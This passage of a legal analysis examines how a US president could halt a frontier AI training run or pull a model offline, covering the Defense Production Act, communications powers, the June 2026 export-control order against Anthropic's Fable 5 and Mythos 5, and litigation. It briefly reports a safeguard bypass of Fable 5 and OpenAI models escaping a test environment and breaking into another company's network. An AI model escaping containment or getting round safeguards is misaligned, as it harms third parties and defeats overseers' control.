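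These objections are weaker if the president demands only that one company say whether its unfinished model could attack the power grid and who could gain access to the weights. Those questions directly concern critical infrastructure, and the answers would help the president judge whether the advisers were right about the danger. The company could keep training while it replied.

### The threat to compel Anthropic

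In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act for the opposite purpose, to make an AI company do more for the military. Anthropic's military contract prohibited the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday evening to accept those terms. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

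Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected the next day. Warren said Congress had not passed the act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the legal answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides.

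The government might have demanded the model Anthropic already sold, without the two contractual limits, which would resemble an ordinary priority order. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms. The government might instead have demanded a retrained model with different safeguards. The same rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic did not supply that model. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) read the threat as the second kind of demand, an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety features, and called it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

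No court had to decide the question, because the administration had apparently dropped the threat by Friday, Lawfare reported. It chose the supply chain designation instead, which Anthropic later challenged in court. Hegseth's demand was still close to the act's normal use, since the government wanted a product that a company was refusing to supply on the government's terms. An order to stop a training run could be further from that use, because the president may not want any product.

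### Using the act to stop a training run

A president could try to stop the run by directing what it needs, such as chips, electricity and data-centre space, to someone else. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to do this under Title I. The Commerce Department could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or it could order the other developers to prioritise different work over dangerous frontier models. The Energy Department could try something similar with electricity.

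The wording of Title I supports this argument. It lets the president allocate facilities to whatever extent he or she thinks appropriate for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Official guidance lists cyberattacks among the dangers Title I can address. The Commerce Department's rules also provide for directives requiring a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to stop using particular materials or facilities.

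Congress modelled the 1950 act on the emergency powers of the Second World War, which the government had used to shut businesses down. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close so that their workers and machinery could go to mines producing metals the war effort needed. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners no compensation. An order to stop training could have much the same effect on an AI company, which would keep its property but could not use it for its chosen purpose.

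The board's aim, however, was to free miners for more important work. An allocation normally moves something scarce from a less important use to a more important one, and a president who takes chips from a training run and leaves them idle has not allocated them to anything. The Commerce Department's rules reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would severely disrupt civilian supply. Mehra points out that the act's declaration of policy refers to ensuring adequate "productive capacity and supply". Bullock and colleagues note that in the pandemic the government used priority orders to increase production, never to prevent it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts might also want clearer words from Congress before they let a president license AI development by deciding who gets chips.

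Bullock and colleagues think such a scheme is possible in theory but unlikely, and call it unprecedentedly aggressive. They do not estimate its chances in court. Mehra's reading of the act leaves little room for it. Ball and Frazier do not think the act supports even compulsory testing. They prefer that companies voluntarily give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to a model two or three weeks before its general release. This early access would give hospitals, utilities and local governments time to strengthen their defences, but it would not protect against a model that was dangerous during training.

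The president would have a better chance with an order that met a real government need. Suppose the Pentagon suddenly needed a great deal of computing power to find and repair software flaws before a dangerous model could exploit them. It could place a DX-rated order for time on the company's processors, and the company would have to interrupt its training run if it could not fill the order otherwise. The government would pay for the time, and a judge would probably hesitate to second-guess the military about what it needed.

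This would only delay the run. The company could save its progress and resume when the Pentagon's work was done, or keep training on any spare processors. The government would also need a separate order, and enough useful work, for every other developer it wanted to stop. Officials would weaken their case if they said publicly that the real purpose was to prevent training.

### Closing communications facilities

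Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) expressly lets a president close communications facilities, with separate powers for radio and wire. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and allowed its use in fewer circumstances than the radio power.

| | Radio | Wire |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must proclaim | War or a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or a need to preserve American neutrality | A state or threat of war involving the United States |
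| What the president may then do | Suspend or amend regulations, close stations and remove their equipment, or let a government department use or control them | The same, for wire facilities and stations |
| How long the power lasts | No fixed limit in the section | Until six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if Congress so resolves |

In both cases the president must also judge that the action is necessary for national security or defence, and the government must pay just compensation when it takes over a station or facility.

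The president can invoke the power over radio more easily than the power over cables, but it is poorly suited to AI. Closing mobile-phone masts would cut some people off from an online model, but it would also block their emergency calls and leave the data centre's cables working. To close those cables, the president would have to proclaim at least a threat of war. A foreign government's cyberattacks might justify that, but the ordinary meaning of "threat of war" does not cover a fear that an American company will lose control of its own model.

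It is unclear how much of a data centre the president could close, even under a threat of war. The act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable between points of origin and reception, along with the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". The cables and routers that connect a data centre to the internet fit this definition well. The government could argue that the computers producing a model's answers are part of the same service, because when someone uses the model online, the question and the answer are both transmissions.

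The company would reply that its processors work out the answer before anyone transmits it. A federal appeals court gave that distinction some support in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), holding that the Federal Communications Commission could not use the act's definitions to regulate what television sets do with a broadcast after receiving it. The argument for closing a training run is weaker still. Processors do send signals to one another by cable during training, but if that made a data centre a wire communication facility, every office with networked computers would be one too.

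Bullock and colleagues rank section 706 below the Defense Production Act, export controls and IEEPA. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject an attempt to base compulsory model reviews on it. Both were considering ways to supervise AI companies, but the section is better suited to the narrower and more urgent task of disconnecting a model that is attacking other computers. During a proclaimed threat of war, the president could order the closure of the outside connections of the data centre running the model. That would block the model's attacks through those connections, but not attacks from copies running elsewhere. A training run with all its data and processors on one site could also continue.

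## Export controls and the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two frontier models offline with a letter, without any proclamation of war or emergency. It relied on export controls, which govern sending goods, software and technology to foreign countries or persons. The U.S. government had never before used them to cut off access to an AI model.

### How a licence requirement works

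The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute on exporting civilian products with military uses. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes the Act's authority as permanent, so it does not lapse as the Defense Production Act does. Officials can use it without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set out what a company may send abroad freely and what needs a licence.

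The regulations cover technology as well as goods. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, a piece of software or another technology. Releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer in California who shares controlled chip designs with an Indian colleague on a work visa has, in law, exported them to India. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

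BIS usually changes the licensing rules by publishing a regulation. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment, and bars the export until the Commerce Department grants a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

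### From the letter to the lifting of controls

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to thirty days before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence.

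At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The licence requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

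Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and each foreign national it missed would have been a possible violation. It therefore disabled both models for everyone within hours but left its older models running.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent another letter on June 26, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

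The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious safeguard failures, and computing power for joint research. The June 30 letter lets the department reimpose controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them.

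### Two accounts of the safeguard bypass

The public heard the government's side mainly from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. According to Sacks, as described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards that he likened to making a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the department used export controls as a last resort. Kessler later testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

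Anthropic first responded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order and a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known. On June 30, after reviewing the Amazon researchers' findings with the government for two weeks, it acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also causes more harmless requests to be refused.

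Anthropic and the government agree that someone got past a safeguard but disagree about how much an attacker would have gained. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer, but it named the models it had tested and described the results. The government has not published the evaluation Kessler mentioned. Anthropic also reports that the department's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Their reported agreement makes the government's evaluation harder to accept without seeing it, though the order may still have been justified, since strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap.

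Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a policy choice underlying the factual dispute. Officials could restrict a model only when it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, which was essentially Anthropic's position. Or they could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, on the grounds that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. The broader test is much easier to administer because officials do not have to know what every rival model can do, but it would cover nearly every frontier model.

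### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the regulations, allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

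Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but they find no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. A risk from Chinese military intelligence does not obviously justify denying access to, for example, a law firm in Toronto.

The first ground may have a procedural flaw. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. If it had not, they asked what entitled it to skip that process (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). A month later, Kessler confirmed in testimony that there had been no interagency review. He said that none was required, but he was describing how BIS issues "is informed" letters, which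 does not settle what the act requires for emerging technologies.

Even if both grounds stand, the department would have to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Whether it could do so depends on what the alleged export is: the model's weights, the model's output, or use of the model over the internet.

### Weights, outputs and remote use

**Model weights** are, as Rozenshtein says, the cleanest fit for export control law, because a company can hand them over as a file. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that access to them is probably a release of technology. IEEPA's exemption for information does not apply to the 2018 act, but the regulations have their own exception for software that is already widely available. The government would therefore do better to act before a company publishes the file.

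Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers and never gives them to customers. An export control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees who worked with them directly, and Fable 5's users could have kept using the model.

**Dangerous outputs** are more promising for the government than they first appear. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of "technology" arguably covers a model's answer if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain equipment or software for cyberattacks. Because the user receives the answer, the company has clearly released something.

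Lutnick's letter instead required a licence for the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone build. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that a blanket ban covers answers nobody has asked for yet, and BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. To justify the ban on this theory, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers, and that argument would depend on the disputed facts of the bypass.

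In practice, the department stopped **remote use** of a running model, the activity it has the weakest legal basis to control. Between 2009 and 2014, BIS issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing. It concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers make with it. The last opinion added that letting customers run software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of that software. Providers of online software built their businesses on that understanding. A person typing questions to Fable 5 looks much like one of those customers, because they see the answers but never the weights or the code.

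The government's best reply is that enough access to a model may give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. The essay argues that if such laborious extraction does not turn access into a release, distillation should not either.

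The advisory opinions are not conclusive. Latham & Watkins' lawyers stress that each one concerned particular facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. A court could accept that a model able to attack power stations differs from accounting software, but it would still have to find authority for the export controls in language that the department had interpreted the opposite way for seventeen years.

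### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter to Anthropic, the House voted to give the department some of the power it later claimed. On January 12, 2026, it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The sponsors were thinking mainly of chips, because American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced ones but not from renting them over the internet. The bill would let the department regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network if the secretary decides that its use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

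That wording is broad enough to cover a running model. It would also give the government a second way to cut off a Chinese company training a model on rented processors in Virginia, one that doesn't require an emergency declaration under IEEPA.

Anyone challenging the June order could cite the debate in support. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI on American chips remotely. The government could answer that legislators often pass bills to remove doubt, and that one House's opinion of an existing statute does not change its meaning. Gabe Amo, a Democrat who supported the bill, said only that the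 law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

An earlier version of the bill passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. After the House passed the current version, it went to the Senate Banking Committee. In late June, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

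In November BIS closed part of the gap itself. Its new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a group of restricted countries that includes China. Because the licence requirement applies to the shipment of the chips, BIS did not need to call remote access an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the department's old position on the cloud without entirely overturning it. The rule concerns chips and servers, and leaves open whether using a model is an export.

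It also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put some model weights on the control list. The Trump administration had declined to enforce the rule since May 2025. An administration that wanted export controls on weights in place before a crisis would have to write a new entry. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could use an existing holding category for newly controlled items, so that developers would at least know in advance what the government was worried about.

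### The lawsuit and the senators' letter

Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, a legal technology company called Legion LegalTech with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to strike down the order, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave the government grounds to argue that the case was moot, and no court appears to have ruled on the order's legality. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from ordinary judicial review.

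On August 3, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent the administration nine questions and asked for answers within thirty days. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), came two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network. The senators accepted that the government must be able to act quickly against real dangers, but they asked what standards it used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict, which agencies made that decision, and how a company could contest it.

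The senators also asked which laws the administration would rely on, and whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States. They asked about cases where officials informally request changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls. They warned that customers who could lose an American model overnight might switch to Chinese ones, and said that a lasting solution required a statute. Bills now before Congress would replace such case-by-case orders with a fixed procedure.

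None of the offices that received the letter responded immediately, according to CyberScoop, and none appears to have replied publicly since. Kessler had already given a partial answer in July. Asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the June directive the mandatory approval system that Trump's executive order had said it was not creating.

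### A model still in training

The June order showed that the executive branch can take a widely used model offline in a few hours, faster than Truman's lawyers thought the 1952 seizure procedure would allow. The order worked because Anthropic could not separate its foreign customers from its American ones. A model in training has no customers, so a similar letter from the president to the imagined company would apply only to foreign employees and to any copying of the weights abroad.

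Those two restrictions would have a stronger legal basis than they had in June, because engineers who work with the weights have access to the technology itself. The practical effect would depend on who worked there. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born. Many of them are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover, so the paper's inference that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers out of their own models overstates the rule's reach. Losing the others could still slow a training run considerably. It could also make the danger worse, because a ban may exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that prompted it, as Rozenshtein notes.

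A company could continue with its remaining staff. Americans training a model on American computers for their own employer are not exporting anything. The Remote Access Security Act would not change that, because it concerns access by foreigners. The 2018 act does cover some activities by Americans, but these involve things such as weapons of mass destruction and support for foreign military intelligence.

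The president could apply pressure indirectly by blocking the models the company already sells and offering to restore them once it paused the training run. Few developers could ignore the loss of their foreign customers for long. But the department would have to justify the licence requirement by the risks of exporting the older models, and its case would be weaker if officials admitted that they wanted to stop the training run. The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took eighteen days to settle, and a developer prepared to lose the revenue could keep training during a similar dispute.

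## What courts would decide, and how fast

Anthropic negotiated its way out of the June controls. The developer in the imagined crisis might instead sue in federal court the same night. A judge could suspend the president's order within hours or leave it in force during months of litigation. That early decision could matter more to a training run than the final judgment.

### Getting to a judge

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A company that had to idle its data centre would easily meet this test. So would a customer that lost a service, such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June controls.

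Hardly anyone, however, could sue to make the government impose a halt. Courts do not treat a fear shared by the general public, such as fear of a dangerous model, as the injury needed to sue. The Supreme Court also held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

The company would sue the official who carried out the order rather than the president, as the steel companies did when they sued Sawyer. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or unauthorised, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency. A company can usually choose between a federal court in Washington and one near its headquarters, which is in San Francisco for most frontier developers.

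The company's lawyers would first ask for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one the same day, and it normally lasts up to fourteen days, with one extension. They would then seek a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the final judgment. To get either order, the company must show that it will probably win, that without the order it will suffer harm no later judgment can repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour granting it.

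In the leading case on that test, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with the government. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because the sonar might injure whales. The Court lifted the limits it was asked to review, reasoning that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the possible harm. A developer could argue that losing its lead over rivals is an irreparable harm. The government would reply that this harm is small compared with a loss of control over the model.

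A company that won its case might get relief only for itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an injunction should generally go no further than the plaintiffs need, so a rival under the same order might have to bring its own suit.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The nearest test so far is the "supply chain risk" label that the Pentagon put on Anthropic after their contract dispute. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

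In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. She found that Anthropic would probably prove that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the procurement statute. Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) quotes her calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The injunction still let the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

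Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

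Lin gave her final ruling on August 27 in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable its model during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government did not contradict this evidence and instead argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

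The statute before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She held that it concerns covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Lin set aside the designation, decided to issue a permanent injunction and refused to delay it even a week.

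On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 procurement law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

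Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that "manipulate" requires deception because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She warned that the majority's reading would force the next supplier to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had taken the opposite side after Lin's ruling, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

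One designation is therefore void and the other stands. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

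In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was partly acting as a customer, and the government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. A president who stopped a training run would be regulating a private business, so the government could not rely on that freedom. It could, however, point to a much greater danger than a contract dispute presents.

### An order that ends before the ruling

Courts have handled urgent disputes with the president at very different speeds. The fastest case below concerned the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that Richard Nixon's administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing. The government had to ask a judge to block publication, whereas in the other cases it acted first and its opponents had to sue.

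| Dispute | Early ruling, counted from the start of the suit | Latest ruling on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | A judge refused a temporary order within a day, and another ruled for the companies after three weeks | Supreme Court, under eight weeks |
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Temporary ban on publication, the same day | Supreme Court, 15 days |
| IEEPA tariffs, 2025–26 | Ruling against the tariffs after six weeks, which an appeals court suspended | Supreme Court, ten months |
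| Anthropic in California, 2026 | Preliminary injunction, 17 days | District court, five and a half months |
| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | Refusal to suspend the designation, 30 days | Appeals court, six and a half months |

The June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted eighteen days. If Anthropic had sued on the first day and Judge Lin had moved as fast as she did in March, she would have issued an injunction on the last day or the day before. A president who needs to stop a training run for two weeks while experts examine the model could probably do so even with an unlawful order, unless a judge immediately granted a restraining order. A halt meant to last a year would have to survive a preliminary injunction hearing within about the first month.

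When the government withdraws an order, it can ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. Courts recognise two exceptions that would help a developer. One covers disputes that end too quickly to be litigated and are likely to recur between the same parties. The other applies when a defendant voluntarily stops the challenged conduct but could easily resume it. The Commerce Department's express power to reimpose the June controls would support both arguments. But a ruling months later would only settle the law for future orders.

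### Deference on the danger, less on the statute

Judges are much more willing to decide what a statute permits than whether a president is right about a threat. *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) shows how far they defer to the president on threats. In September 2017, Trump restricted entry by nationals of eight countries, most with Muslim majorities, under a law that applies whenever the president "finds" that admitting certain foreigners would harm the national interest. The Supreme Court upheld the restrictions 5–4.

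Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the law "exudes deference to the President in every clause". It required only that the President make a finding, and Trump had made one after several agencies reviewed many countries. Roberts doubted that courts could examine whether the finding was persuasive, but he still checked whether the restrictions conflicted with the rest of immigration law. On the claim of religious discrimination, he considered Trump's hostile remarks about Muslims but asked only whether the policy had a plausible connection to security.

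The law in that case concerned foreigners seeking entry, an area where presidents have unusual latitude. A domestic company would argue that its own case deserves closer review. But like that law, IEEPA and the Defense Production Act leave the first judgment to the president.

Somin (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, observes that the Supreme Court has ruled against presidents in several recent emergency cases, including the tariff case, without deciding whether the emergency was real. He thinks judges should decide that too, and rejects the argument that the executive's expertise entitles it to deference. Supporters of deference usually reply that presidents have access to intelligence that judges lack and must act before the evidence is complete.

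The expertise argument is weaker than usual for AI, because the developer may understand the model better than the government does. The Pentagon's mistake about remote access to Claude, Anthropic's model, is an example. But the model's opacity can also help the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and that she and Katsas suggested its unpredictability could help justify the designation. That reasoning would apply to every frontier model. Lin reasoned instead that if all such models are opaque, opacity cannot be a reason to single out one company.

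A court may also consider whether an order actually addresses the declared threat. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed over drug trafficking, partly because they put pressure on foreign governments instead of dealing with drugs directly. Higher courts later decided the case on other grounds, so the question remains open. A developer would have good reason to raise this argument if an order cited an emergency over foreign spies to halt domestic training.

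### Statutes that limit review

Congress has limited judicial review of some emergency decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the rulemaking and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer could not ask a judge to set aside an export order simply because officials gave poor reasons, although that was a large part of why the Pentagon's designation failed before Judge Lin.

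A company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution or that officials acted wholly outside their powers. A federal appeals court recognised both kinds of claim in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a prosecution under an earlier export law. But showing that officials acted wholly outside their powers requires more than an ordinary legal error, and the Supreme Court in 2025 compared such a claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Courts would therefore apply one of the most lenient forms of review to the department's control of remote access to a model, the part of the June order with the weakest legal basis.

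Other statutes protect the government less. The Defense Production Act excuses officials from ordinary rulemaking procedures but does not remove judicial review. Courts also review sanctions decisions under IEEPA, though the government may show the judge classified evidence that the company cannot see. The 2018 procurement law allows review only in the D.C. Circuit, which is why Anthropic needed two lawsuits.

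Even when a statute strongly bars judicial review, courts may still hear constitutional claims. In 2012 Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The foreign investment statute bars courts from reviewing such a presidential decision, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it.

### Free speech

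In their 2025 study of litigation risk, Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment likely protects AI algorithms but not model weights. They base this view on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. Judges held that source code, which programmers read, is expression, but did not extend that holding to the object code that machines run. The case never reached the Supreme Court and binds no court today.

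**Training** is the activity the president most wants to stop. The developer's best argument is that preventing a model from being trained also prevents anyone from speaking through it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, and a company could compare computing power to ink. The government would cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), which let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped book sales, but the state was regulating conduct unrelated to the books. The government has the better argument if it stops a training run because the model may attack computers or escape control. Its case would be weaker if officials complained about the political views in the model's output.

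Publishing weights looks more like speech, because the developer is releasing information to the public and researchers study weights to learn how models work. The government would argue, as it would about IEEPA's exemption for information, that weights are more like a machine part than a text. A court could give publication some protection and still uphold a narrow ban on a dangerous model.

**Serving outputs** affects the people who use a model to write, research and argue. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects text that people create with a model, but gives the model no speech rights of its own. Courts have barely begun to address these questions. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

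If the First Amendment applies, the outcome depends heavily on the form of the restriction. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing system for models because it can include procedural safeguards. They are more doubtful that courts would let the government classify AI research. A ban on publishing it would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It failed to do so in the Pentagon Papers case. An overnight order has few of the safeguards that make licensing acceptable, so their conclusion about licensing does not apply to it.

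The Supreme Court has been receptive to security arguments where Congress acted first. In January 2025, a week after hearing argument, it unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold the app. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and deferred to the political branches' concerns about Chinese access to Americans' data. A president acting alone under an old statute would have no comparable judgment from Congress to rely on.

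A developer can also win by proving that the government had a bad motive, whatever the legal status of its model. Lin found retaliation because Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "woke" politics and "arrogance", and because the Pentagon, in its memo, held the company's statements to the press against it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. A president who halts a training run would have a stronger defense after applying the same test to every developer and keeping the company's politics out of it.

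### Due process

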